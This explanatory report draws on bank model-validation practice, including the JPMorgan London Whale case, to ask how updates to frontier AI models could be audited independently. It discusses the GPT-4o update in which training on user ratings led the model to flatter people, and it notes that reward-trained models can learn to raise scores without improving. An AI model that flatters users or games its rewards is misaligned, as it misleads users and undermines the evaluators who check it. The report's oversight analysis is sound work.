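# What bank model-risk validation practice offers for auditing frontier model updates

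## Bank models, frontier models and what an update changes

In banking, model validation means checking whether a model works as intended and what its limits are. Banks give this job to people who did not build the model. US banks have done this under supervisory guidance issued in 2011, which supervisors replaced in April 2026.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that develop these models, called labs, change them often, sometimes under a new name and sometimes without an announcement. Each change makes something work differently than before, and someone other than the model's builders ought to find out how. Banks have decades of practice at checking models independently in this way. However, their rules do not bind labs, and US supervisors left generative AI out of the scope of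 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), even where banks use it. Whether a bank practice suits a frontier model therefore depends on how alike the two kinds of model are.

### What a bank model does

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The narrower 2026 definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

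Credit scores are the most familiar example. *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, lists factors that include a person's bill-paying history, unpaid debt, recent applications for credit and the age of their accounts. A formula turns these into a number, usually between 300 and 850, which lenders use to decide whether to lend, how much, and at what interest rate. *Credit Scores*, a primer from the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, says the score is meant to express how likely the borrower is to default in the next 24 months. After two years, the lender can compare the predictions with the actual defaults.

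Value at risk (VaR) is the trading loss a bank expects to exceed on only a stated small share of days. The 99% VaR is the smallest amount that tomorrow's loss has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. A common way to compute it is to take, say, the last 500 trading days, apply each day's price moves to the bank's current positions, and rank the 500 resulting losses. The sixth largest is the 99% VaR, because only five of the 500 losses, or 1%, are larger.

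Suppose the answer is $10 million. The bank should then expect to lose more than that on two or three of a year's 250 trading days. If it does so on twelve, the model probably needs repair. The figure does not show how bad the worst days could get, because a loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million each count as one day above $10 million.

Banks use value at risk (VaR) and similar measures to calculate how much capital to hold against their trading positions, as *Model Risk Management* (2021) explains. This was the handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. One input to a VaR model is the current value of the trading positions, which often comes from other models, so an error in a pricing model can cause an error in the VaR figure.

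### How a model does harm

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused.

A model can produce wrong results even when its formula is sound, and a validator who studies only the formula would miss the error. On March 17, 2022, the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a server that ran scoring models. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), some inputs that depend on dates, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, were then based on a fixed date instead of the current one. The scoring formulas used these stale inputs until April 8. By Equifax's own count, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB found that thousands may have received worse credit offers. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings.

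Misuse can make a good model dangerous. A credit model might predict default rates of 1% for one group of borrowers and 3% for another when the true rates are 2% and 6%. It ranks the groups correctly, so a lender that uses it only to decide whom to approve first may do well. But a lender that uses it to set interest rates will charge too little and lose money. The OCC handbook calls getting the order right "discriminatory power" and getting the numbers right "predictive power", and a model can have one without the other.

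Banks can misuse a model in several ways. Some knowingly apply an existing model to a new product or market. Others keep using a model while their customers or markets change, until it is working in conditions its builders didn't consider. A manager can also misuse a sound model by misreading its output, for example by taking a VaR of $10 million as the most the bank could lose.

### Three lines of defence

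Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called the three lines of defence. The Basel Committee, the international committee of bank supervisors, describes them in its principles, *Corporate governance* (2026). The first line is the business that takes the risk, the second is independent risk and compliance staff, and the third is internal audit.

A mortgage division that wants a new credit model owns that model and is responsible for its performance. Under the OCC handbook, the division's duties include making sure the model is validated, promptly identifying new or changed models, and giving validators the information they need. The duty to report changes is important because validators can't review a change they don't know about.

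Independent risk staff then validate the model. They test its inputs and outputs, question its assumptions, and report their findings and any disagreements with the division to senior management. They should also have the authority to restrict the model's use. Good validation provides what bankers call "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed.

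Internal auditors review the risk staff's validation of a model without repeating it. They check that the validation took place on time and that the validators had an incentive to look for faults. They also check that the bank's list of models is complete and that staff follow the written procedure for updates.

The separation between model builders and validators is weaker in practice than on paper. The two groups tend to have very similar technical training, and the handbook warns that they may consult one another informally until they are no longer independent. The OCC withdrew the handbook in April 2026 (OCC, *Bulletin 2026-13*, 2026), but the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance keeps the same role for internal audit where a bank involves it in model risk.

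### How a lab makes a frontier model

A frontier model begins with pretraining. The lab trains a very large neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not yet behave like a helpful assistant.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process in which the lab first trains the model on ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, the lab rates each one, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The lab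 repeats this an enormous number of times.

People cannot rate that many responses, so labs automate the rating. One way is to use a reward model. Raters pick the better of two answers, and the lab trains a separate model to give the preferred answers higher scores. That model can then score new answers without human raters. For some tasks, a lab can instead use an automatic grader, which tests a program the model has written or compares its answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Labs also use language models to grade answers against written criteria. OpenAI combines signals from several such sources, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight it gives each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

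The reward model looks more like a bank model than anything else in this process. It takes an input and returns a number that stands in for something harder to observe, much as a credit score stands in for a default that has not happened yet. But while a lender scores applicants as they are, a lab scores a response and then changes the model that wrote it so that the next response scores higher. The nearest banking equivalent would be a lender that coached every applicant, thousands of times, in whatever raised their score. Some of that coaching might make applicants more likely to repay, but some would raise their scores without making repayment more likely.

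### What an update can touch

Users interact with a version of a model, which is a fixed combination of weights, system prompt, filters, routing and serving software. An update is any change to a version that can alter its behaviour, whether or not the result gets a new name.

New post-training changes the weights. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, all under the same name. A change to the reward model also affects the finished model through its weights, but the reward model stays inside the lab, so an auditor who receives only the finished version never sees it.

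The system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives with each user's message. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction telling its models to be less wordy in Claude Code, its programming tool. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction made the models worse at coding, and the company removed it four days later. In March, Anthropic had also lowered the tool's default reasoning setting from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. That change was one of three behind six weeks of complaints about quality, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), and the model's weights stayed the same throughout.

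Filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. If a lab makes a filter stricter, the model appears to refuse more questions, even though the model itself has not changed.

Routing determines which server, and sometimes which model, handles a request. Serving software runs the weights and picks each piece of text from the probabilities the model produces. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in both during August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third came from a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and could make the software discard the most likely next piece of text.

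The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. If it had affected requests at random, a tester who sent 100 separate prompts would have had about a 45% chance of missing it (0.992 multiplied by itself 100 times). The real chance was probably higher because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a tester could hold a long conversation without reaching a faulty server. After a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers, the share of affected requests grew, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

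This case closely resembles Equifax's. In both, engineers changed the systems around a model, and the outputs went wrong even though the model itself had not changed.

### One update, from training run to users

Suppose users complain that a lab's assistant rambles, and the lab decides to train it to give shorter answers. The lab and the update are invented, but the merging of changes and the tests before release follow the process OpenAI described in 2025.

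1. The lab sets its aim and collects data. Raters compare pairs of answers, with instructions to prefer the shorter one when both are right. A reviewer can read the instructions and judge a sample of pairs again, to see how often raters chose a short answer that was wrong.
2. Engineers retrain the reward model on these comparisons. A reviewer can try it on new pairs, including some awkward ones, such as a brisk wrong answer against a longer correct one.
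3. The training run begins. If the lab saves copies of the weights along the way, someone can compare an early copy with a late one, using a test that played no part in the training. Rising reward with falling accuracy would mean that the run had gone wrong, however good its own numbers looked.
4. Engineers merge the change with others. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in a single model. They may interact, so someone has to test the combination as well.
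5. The merged model goes through tests before release. OpenAI uses fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and safety tests. For its most capable models it also checks whether they could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or bioweapons.
6. The lab assembles the version, with its system prompt, filters, routing and serving software. A reviewer can repeat the earlier tests on the assembled version, since a test of the weights alone would miss a fault in any of the other parts.
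7. A small number of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, an arrangement known as an A/B test. The lab compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use. For this update the results would show whether people like shorter answers. They would show much less about whether a shorter answer on medicines had left out a warning.
8. Everyone gets the new version. The lab can keep testing it in live use, read complaints and, if need be, bring the old one back.

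A bank would find most of these checkpoints familiar. It is less clear which bank checks still work for a general-purpose model that changes often and whose behaviour comes from training that rewards high scores.

A credit score has one job, and borrowers' repayments eventually show how well it did that job. A general-purpose model is harder to judge. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT by April 2025, across every culture and context. No single outcome would ever show whether its answers had been good. Misuse is also harder to define when the developer has not specified a particular use.

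The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted. An annual review could miss some changes to a frontier model, because a lab can change a system prompt and change it back within a week.

Training for high scores may be the hardest part to deal with, because it affects the test results that a validator relies on as evidence. A validator has some reason to trust a credit model that does well on data its builders never used. But a frontier model has been trained at length to produce whatever earns a high rating, so a validator whose tests resemble those ratings may mostly be measuring how well the training worked.

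## What supervisors ask of banks

The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote the 2011 guidance, which remained the main US text on checking bank models for fifteen years. It applied to every bank the two agencies supervised, but they asked less of a community bank with a few simple models than of a large bank that relied on complex ones. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted the text in 2017, and its version generally exempted banks with less than $1 billion in assets (FDIC, 2024).

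### The 2011 guidance

The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) divides a model into three components: one brings in data and assumptions, one turns them into estimates, and one reports the estimates in a form managers can use. Validators should check all three. A bank could calculate its value at risk correctly and still go wrong because the figure was reported without a note that it excluded one trading desk.

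A model's inputs could be expert opinions or other qualitative material, as long as its output was a number. More qualitative methods fell outside the definition, but the agencies wanted banks to have a rigorous control process for those too.

Validation had three parts. Suppose, for example, that a mortgage model predicts that 2% of a bank's 10,000 borrowers will default within two years.

A validator first evaluates the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data are fit for its purpose. The validator reads the developers' documentation, asks why they chose this method over others, and checks whether the borrowers in their data resemble the bank's own. The validator also changes the inputs slightly to see how much the predictions change. If a 1% change in incomes doubled the predicted defaults, the model would be unstable.

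Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate, that the code is correct, that only approved people can change it, and that every change is logged. These checks are meant to catch errors like Equifax's in 2022, when a change to server code fed stale dates into sound scoring formulas. Staff also compare the model's output with another model's, though the agencies warned that a close match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". Finally, they track overrides, cases where a loan officer ignores or alters the model's output. A high override rate often means that the model needs rebuilding.

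Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what actually happened. The mortgage model predicted 200 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the actual number would fall between 172 and 228 about 95% of the time, and 320 defaults would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But borrowers do not default independently, because a recession hits many of them at once. A validator who saw 320 defaults would have to work out whether the developers had left something out of the model or the economy had worsened. When developers adjusted a model, the agencies wanted the bank to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. A new version that did no better probably needed more work before it replaced the old one.

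Banks were to validate a model before first using it and again after any material change. If validators found serious faults, the bank was to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until the faults were fixed. If validators could not do the work in time, for instance because the data did not exist yet, the bank had to tell users and senior managers and put other controls in place. Labs will often be in that position, because many of a frontier model's answers never have a recorded outcome.

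### Effective challenge

The agencies' guiding principle was effective challenge, which they said depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence among the people checking the models.

People have better incentives to challenge a model when they are separate from those who built it, have no stake in the verdict, and work somewhere that pays and promotes staff for finding faults. The agencies wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", and they didn't treat separation as an end in itself. Developers could do some of the validation, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and carried out further checks.

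The agencies also saw limits to criticism from a model's users, who are less likely to question a result that favors them. A trader has little reason to complain about a model that understates the risk of the trader's positions. A lab that relies on users' ratings has a similar problem, because a user pleased with a wrong answer is unlikely to report it.

To be competent, a validator needs technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. A validator of mortgage models can learn how mortgage lending works, but validating a frontier model would require familiarity with medicine, law, programming and many other fields, which is more than any small team has.

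Influence comes from formal authority, standing within the organisation and the support of senior managers. The agencies suggested that a record of models the bank changed because of validation would be evidence of influence, and an outsider could look for such a record. If a team has reviewed fifty models and never got one changed, the models may all have been good, but more likely the team found too little or nobody listened.

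### What changed in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. They kept the three parts of validation and the principle of effective challenge, but narrowed or loosened much of the rest.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only "complex" methods, with "mathematical" gone from the list; no simple arithmetic or rule-based software without such theories |
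| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What harm | Any adverse consequence, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method, data and rate of change |
| Use before validation | When a lack of data or other limitations ruled validation out | In some circumstances, such as an urgent business need |
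| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

The narrower definition of harm may make sense for supervisors who worry mainly about banks failing, but it would suit a lab badly. Most of the harm from a bad update would fall on users or on people who never used the model, and much of it would never appear in the lab's financial accounts.

The exception for urgent business needs also calls for some caution, because a lab with a competitor's release a week away could describe almost any update as urgent. A bank that uses the exception should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

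The 2011 text said that people who neither built nor used a model should generally validate it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies have removed that sentence and now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They still ask for enough independence to keep the review objective, and they still list misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a conflict to manage. The change is defensible, since a separate department can do poor work. But outsiders can check a reporting line quickly, whereas to judge rigour they have to read the reviews, and labs publish only part of theirs.

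The agencies also state that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an important model that nobody has validated therefore needs to show more than a departure from the guidance to criticize the bank. CRA (2026), a consultancy, still advises banks to be ready to explain which of their methods count as models, which of those are material, and why some get stricter controls than others.

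The most important exclusion for this report is in footnote 3, where the agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave both out of scope. (Agentic AI takes actions, such as sending a payment, instead of only producing text.) Other kinds of AI stay in scope, such as a program that flags suspicious card transactions. Oddly, a lab's reward model would arguably be in scope if a bank used it for an important purpose, because it only returns a score, but the assistant trained on those scores would not be.

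### What fills the gap

For AI outside its scope, the footnote leaves banks to choose controls through their own risk management. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it as of early December 2026.

Federal regulators have already begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a June Reuters report summarised in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have gone further. In September their umbrella group published the questions examiners may ask, the documents they may request, and a set of risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

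The OCC followed on November 4 with a framework for its own examiners, announced in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order from the same autumn, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, including even an ordinary customer-service chatbot. The agency also disclosed that it had prepared the framework with AI's help and that a human had reviewed and approved it.

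The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to refund disputed card payments. An examiner might ask:

- which refunds the agent may make, and which systems it can open;
- what would happen if it paid the wrong people, and whether the bank could get the money back;
- whether a person approves each refund in advance or only watches, with the power to step in;
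- who answers for the agent's mistakes;
- how the bank would shut the agent off and keep making refunds without it;
- what evidence there is that these controls work.

The main principle is that a bank's control "could increase with the potential consequences" of an agent's failure or misuse. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This principle is a better starting point than the 2026 definition of a model, which leaves out much rule-based software regardless of how much damage it could do.

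The framework is more tentative on validation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that some model-risk principles "may be instructive", but banks may adapt them. Reasons to adapt them include how fast a system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same question, and whether an outside supplier keeps updating it. Banks may also reassess a use of AI after a material change, and monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

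Rare events matter even more at a lab's scale. If a new version gave dangerous advice to one in a million of its 500 million weekly users, 500 people a week would receive it, but the average rating would hardly change.

The framework sets no requirements for banks, and its components mostly describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. It also starts from a specific use at a specific bank. An examiner can ask whether an agent handles refunds properly, but a lab's update changes the model underlying that agent and thousands of other products at once, and the lab doesn't know what most of those products do.

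### Britain and Canada

British supervisors kept AI inside their general rules for models. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in a supervisory statement, the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. It has five principles:

1. Identify models and classify them by risk.
2. Govern them properly, with a named senior manager responsible for the overall framework.
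3. Develop, implement and use them soundly.
4. Have them validated independently.
5. Use mitigants for the risk that remains, such as restrictions or adjustments.

The statement applies to models that inform business decisions "regardless of technology", including those bought from suppliers, and it mentions AI. But the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) limits the statement to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

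In 2026, the PRA made small changes to the passage on implementation and self-assessment in SS1/23 (PRA, 2026). From April 16, it also expected the same firms to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 (PRA, *LIAF01/26*, 2026). The US agencies published their exclusion of generative AI the next day. The PRA has not written separate rules for AI, but in October 2025 it discussed with 21 firms how to apply SS1/23 to AI (PRA, 2025). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as a live expectation "with enforcement bite".

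Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline covers banks, insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. A bank that uses the same generative model in Toronto, London and New York could therefore find that two of its supervisors treat it as a model and the third does not.

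### Should the rules cover generative AI?

The Bank Policy Institute, a US lobby group for banks, wanted the 2011 guidance narrowed and eventually called for its repeal. According to PYMNTS, it argued that supervisors had designed the guidance for deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, and that applying it to generative AI had delayed new or updated tools by up to nine months.

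OpenAI updated GPT-4o about once every ten weeks in the model's first year. At that pace, a lab would release three or four updates during a nine-month review, and the bank would be approving a version that the lab had already replaced.

However, nine months is the upper end of a lobby group's estimate, which doesn't separate delay caused by the guidance from delay caused by how banks chose to apply it. Banks' senior model-risk executives opposed repeal and wanted consistent supervision and audit of models, according to *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. These executives have some interest in keeping rules that create work for their departments, but they also see what validation catches.

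Supervisors mostly sided with the lobby group on scope. Michelle Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that fast-moving technology may need a different approach.

A more technical objection comes from a community blog post by FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance. It argues that the 2011 guidance was for systems "whose conceptual soundness could be expressed in a few equations" and never suited systems whose behaviour depends on a prompt, a set of tools and a supplier's unannounced weekly update. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) wants supervisors to look more at outcomes than at processes, because users can ask a language model for almost anything and it may behave in ways nobody planned.

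Patrick Harker, a Wharton professor who was president of the Philadelphia Fed until 2025, takes the opposite view. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), he argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. The 2011 text offers some support, because the agencies did not tie it to any particular technology and planned for cases in which validators couldn't use their usual methods. In its summary, the Federal Reserve asks banks in that position to pay more attention to a model's limitations and to consider restricting its use or relying on other models.

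Banks' experience under the old guidance doesn't fully support either side. Risk.net reported in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* that most banks classified Microsoft Copilot and similar products as productivity tools, which let them skip validation and start using the products quickly.

The dispute has since moved into politics. In September, a group of state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop recent limits on supervisory criticism, citing the growing risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

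The speed of AI development is a good argument against annual reviews and fixed lists of tests, which would soon be out of date. It is a much weaker argument against effective challenge, in which someone skilled and independent checks each change and has the power to hold it back. A model that changes every ten weeks needs this at least as much as a credit model that changes every few years, though it is less clear how much of a review that person could finish in ten weeks.

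## Two updates that passed review and failed: JPMorgan in 2012 and GPT-4o in 2025

In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a value at risk (VaR) model that halved the reported risk of one of the bank's units. The unit's trades later lost at least $6.2 billion. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in most of its tests, then withdrew it within days because the model had started to flatter people.

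The bank's failure is much better documented than GPT-4o's. Almost everything public about the causes of GPT-4o's failure comes from two posts by OpenAI. For *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected nearly 90,000 documents, reviewed more than 200 recorded phone calls and message exchanges, and quoted at length from a report by the bank's own task force. A senior JPMorgan executive led the task force, and Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force's view of Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, matched Dimon's own. According to the magazine CFO, the task force did criticize Dimon a little, finding that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". Its technical findings are easier to trust because they embarrassed the bank.

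### Why JPMorgan wanted a new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. It kept most of the money in safe bonds, but a team in London traded credit default swaps and similar contracts. A credit default swap works somewhat like insurance, as Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick explain in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (2014). The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named company defaults. But the buyer need not have lent the company anything, so traders can also use swaps to bet. The bank said it meant the London portfolio to offset some of the risk on its loans.

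The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. Both applied to a 95% VaR, so the bank expected a larger loss on 12 or 13 trading days a year. To calculate the figure, it took the past 264 trading days and averaged the 33 worst losses. (If losses follow a bell curve, the average of the worst eighth falls almost exactly where only 5% of losses are larger.)

The bank gave two reasonable grounds for replacing the CIO's model. New international capital rules were coming, and staff in the unit thought the old model overstated risk. Patrick Hagan, the mathematician who built the new model, told the subcommittee that the bank had not lost more than its VaR on any day in the previous year. The expected number was 12 or 13 days, so it was fair to re-examine the old model.

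The unit also wanted a lower number because the bank had told it to cut its risk-weighted assets. This total, in which riskier assets count for more, determines how much capital a bank must hold. On December 22, 2011, Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, emailed the head of the CIO a plan to cut the total by $13 billion. He expected $7 billion of this to come from changes to models, including $500 million from the VaR model, and only $2 billion from shrinking the portfolio.

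Hagan, who worked with the traders and reported to Martin-Artajo, had never designed a VaR model before. He adapted this one in about two months from another model he was already working on, and said he had felt "rushed".

The traders had been buying more protection against defaults, and on January 16 the CIO exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. The breach lasted four days. The CIO's chief risk officer told the bank's chief risk officer that the traders were offsetting some positions but that, "most importantly", a new model was coming that would cut the portfolio's VaR by 44%. The subcommittee found no significant action to reduce the VaR other than changing the model.

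On January 23, Dimon and the chief risk officer raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The email requesting the increase mentioned the new model and the expected 44% drop. Each replied, "I approve." Dimon later said he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk staff.

### How the bank tested and approved it

The bank's Model Review Group had to approve the model. The group belonged to the risk division, not to the CIO, so the model had an independent validator, at least formally.

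Normally the bank ran a new model alongside the old one for several months and looked into any differences. This time, according to the bank's task force, the reviewers did not compare the two models' results. They did only limited backtesting, because the CIO lacked the data for more. When a Senate office asked about the testing, the bank replied that the question "touched a nerve" and that it was "not proud" of what it had done.

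The reviewers found that staff calculated the VaR by hand on spreadsheets, a process they called "error prone". They asked the CIO for plans to fix this and other faults, and for completion dates. Nobody set any dates, and the CIO never completed the plans. The OCC, the bank's main supervisor, later concluded that the bank should have met these conditions before using the model.

The reviewers were also under pressure to finish quickly. Martin-Artajo had told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the flaws. On January 27, a member of the bank's model-risk staff agreed in an email that if the January tests looked all right, the unit should start using the model before the review was complete.

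The new model was approved on January 30, and the bank applied it to its figures for January 27. The CIO's VaR for that day was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

The OCC received copies of the bank's emails about the change and asked no questions. Banks did not need the OCC's permission for VaR models they used only to manage their own risk.

### What the reviewers missed

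One of the worst faults was a division error. The model measured the portfolio's volatility using changes in hazard rates, which are estimates of how likely a company is to default in a short period. The spreadsheet divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates, when Hagan had meant it to divide by their average.

Suppose a company's hazard rate rises from 2% to 3%. The change is 1 percentage point and the average is 2.5%, so the relative change should be 40%. Dividing by the sum, 5%, instead of the average gives 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so every change came out half as large as it should have been. The task force concluded that the error "likely had the effect of muting volatility by a factor of two" and that it lowered the VaR.

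The division error could account for much of the drop from $132 million to $66 million, but the new model's different method and other errors, including one in its estimates of correlation, may also have contributed. One component of the model had never gone through review.

A reviewer could have seen that something was wrong without finding the bad formula. In a paper on the method, Hagan had called the model conservative because its known problems would generally lead to a higher VaR. But on its first day, the model cut the CIO's VaR by 50%. Hagan said he was very surprised when staff told him this. He told the subcommittee that he had never fully understood the old model and did not know exactly why his own gave lower results. He could not have explained the difference if anyone had asked him in January, and that alone should have stopped the approval.

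The model was also poorly run from day to day. Hagan had asked for money to build a database but never got enough, so he typed trading data into several spreadsheets each day, often for hours. He thus both built and operated the model, with few controls on his work. He and others frequently changed formulas and code.

The CIO also kept its old limit of $95 million. Someone had recommended lowering it to $70 million when the new model came in, but the unit was reviewing all its limits at the time. "Everything can't happen at once," Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, told investigators. Because the new model gave half the old figure, the $95 million limit now allowed about as much risk as a $190 million limit had before.

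The traders used the extra room under the limit to expand their portfolio from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012, measured by the net amount of debt the contracts covered. On April 6, the CIO's VaR was $68 million under the new model, comfortably within the limit, but would have been $192 million under the old one.

The model was only one cause of the loss. The traders made the losing trades, and managers let them continue despite several other warnings. In early March, for example, another group in the bank calculated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year. The CIO's chief market risk officer forwarded the figures to Martin-Artajo, commenting that they looked "like garbage". By December the actual loss had reached $6.2 billion. The two figures are close partly by luck, because a worst-case estimate isn't a forecast, but the bank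 should have taken an estimate that large more seriously.

Still, under the old model, the CIO would have been over its limit continuously from mid-January. Dimon told Congress that the new model had allowed the traders to take more risk and had "contributed to what happened". An OCC model expert told the subcommittee that without the hurried approval, the traders would have had to reduce their risk.

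### How the bank found the fault

The bank did not discover the problem by monitoring the model. Drew stopped the trading on March 23 after learning that the portfolio had breached a different limit, on how much it would lose if the cost of protection rose by a tenth. On April 6, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal reported that a trader nicknamed the London Whale had built enormous positions. A week later Dimon called the matter a "tempest in a teapot".

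On the same day, the bank published an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter. InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR* reports that the bank went back to the old model in May and revised the average to $129 million. Both figures covered the same trades and differed only because of the model.

The bank had not mentioned the new model in April. It later told securities regulators that it had not needed to, because it had reversed this "interim change" before filing its quarterly report, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan tells SEC new VaR model didn’t require prior disclosure*. Readers could not have known that the April figure and the previous quarter's came from different models. An auditor comparing a lab's published scores over time could likewise miss a change to the test between releases.

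Restoring the old model corrected the VaR figure but couldn't undo the trades. The bank needed the rest of the year to close its positions, while other investors who knew about them traded against the bank.

### What the bank changed

JPMorgan replaced the senior managers responsible and took back some of their pay. The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the board approved changes that gave risk staff more authority. The board's risk committee would receive regular reports on model approvals and breaches of major limits, and would have to agree before the bank hired or fired its chief risk officer. Internal audit would add people who understood risk and examine the risk division more systematically.

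These measures address what went wrong better than a rule about spreadsheets would, because the reviewers already knew the spreadsheets were unsafe. They approved the model anyway, with conditions that nobody followed up on.

The OCC told the bank in November 2012 that its management of VaR models was "weak" and amounted to an unsafe banking practice. In 2013 the bank paid regulators about $1.02 billion in penalties over the affair, for failings that went well beyond the model.

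Senate staff recommended investigating models that substantially lower a bank's reported risk. This rule is easy to apply and would have flagged the CIO's model on its first day. An auditor of a frontier model could similarly ask for an explanation whenever a new version scores much better on a test than the previous one. This would not help detect a fault that leaves the scores looking normal.

JPMorgan used at least four VaR models for the portfolio between January 2012 and April 2013, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*. One, introduced in the third quarter of 2012, again lowered the CIO's average VaR, by $17 million. The subcommittee saw an "ongoing pattern" of lowering VaR by changing the model. That judgment may be unfair, since a lower figure is sometimes more accurate, but after the first change the bank could hardly expect outsiders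 to assume the new figures were.

### Why OpenAI updated GPT-4o

OpenAI wanted to improve GPT-4o's default personality so that the model would feel more intuitive and work better across tasks. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

In one of these changes, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had a sensible reason, because a thumbs-down usually means something is wrong with the answer. As at JPMorgan, the people who wanted the update could point to a real problem it might solve.

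### How OpenAI tested and approved it

The update went through OpenAI's usual stages of testing. It generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, including those on behavior, and the small group of people who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it.

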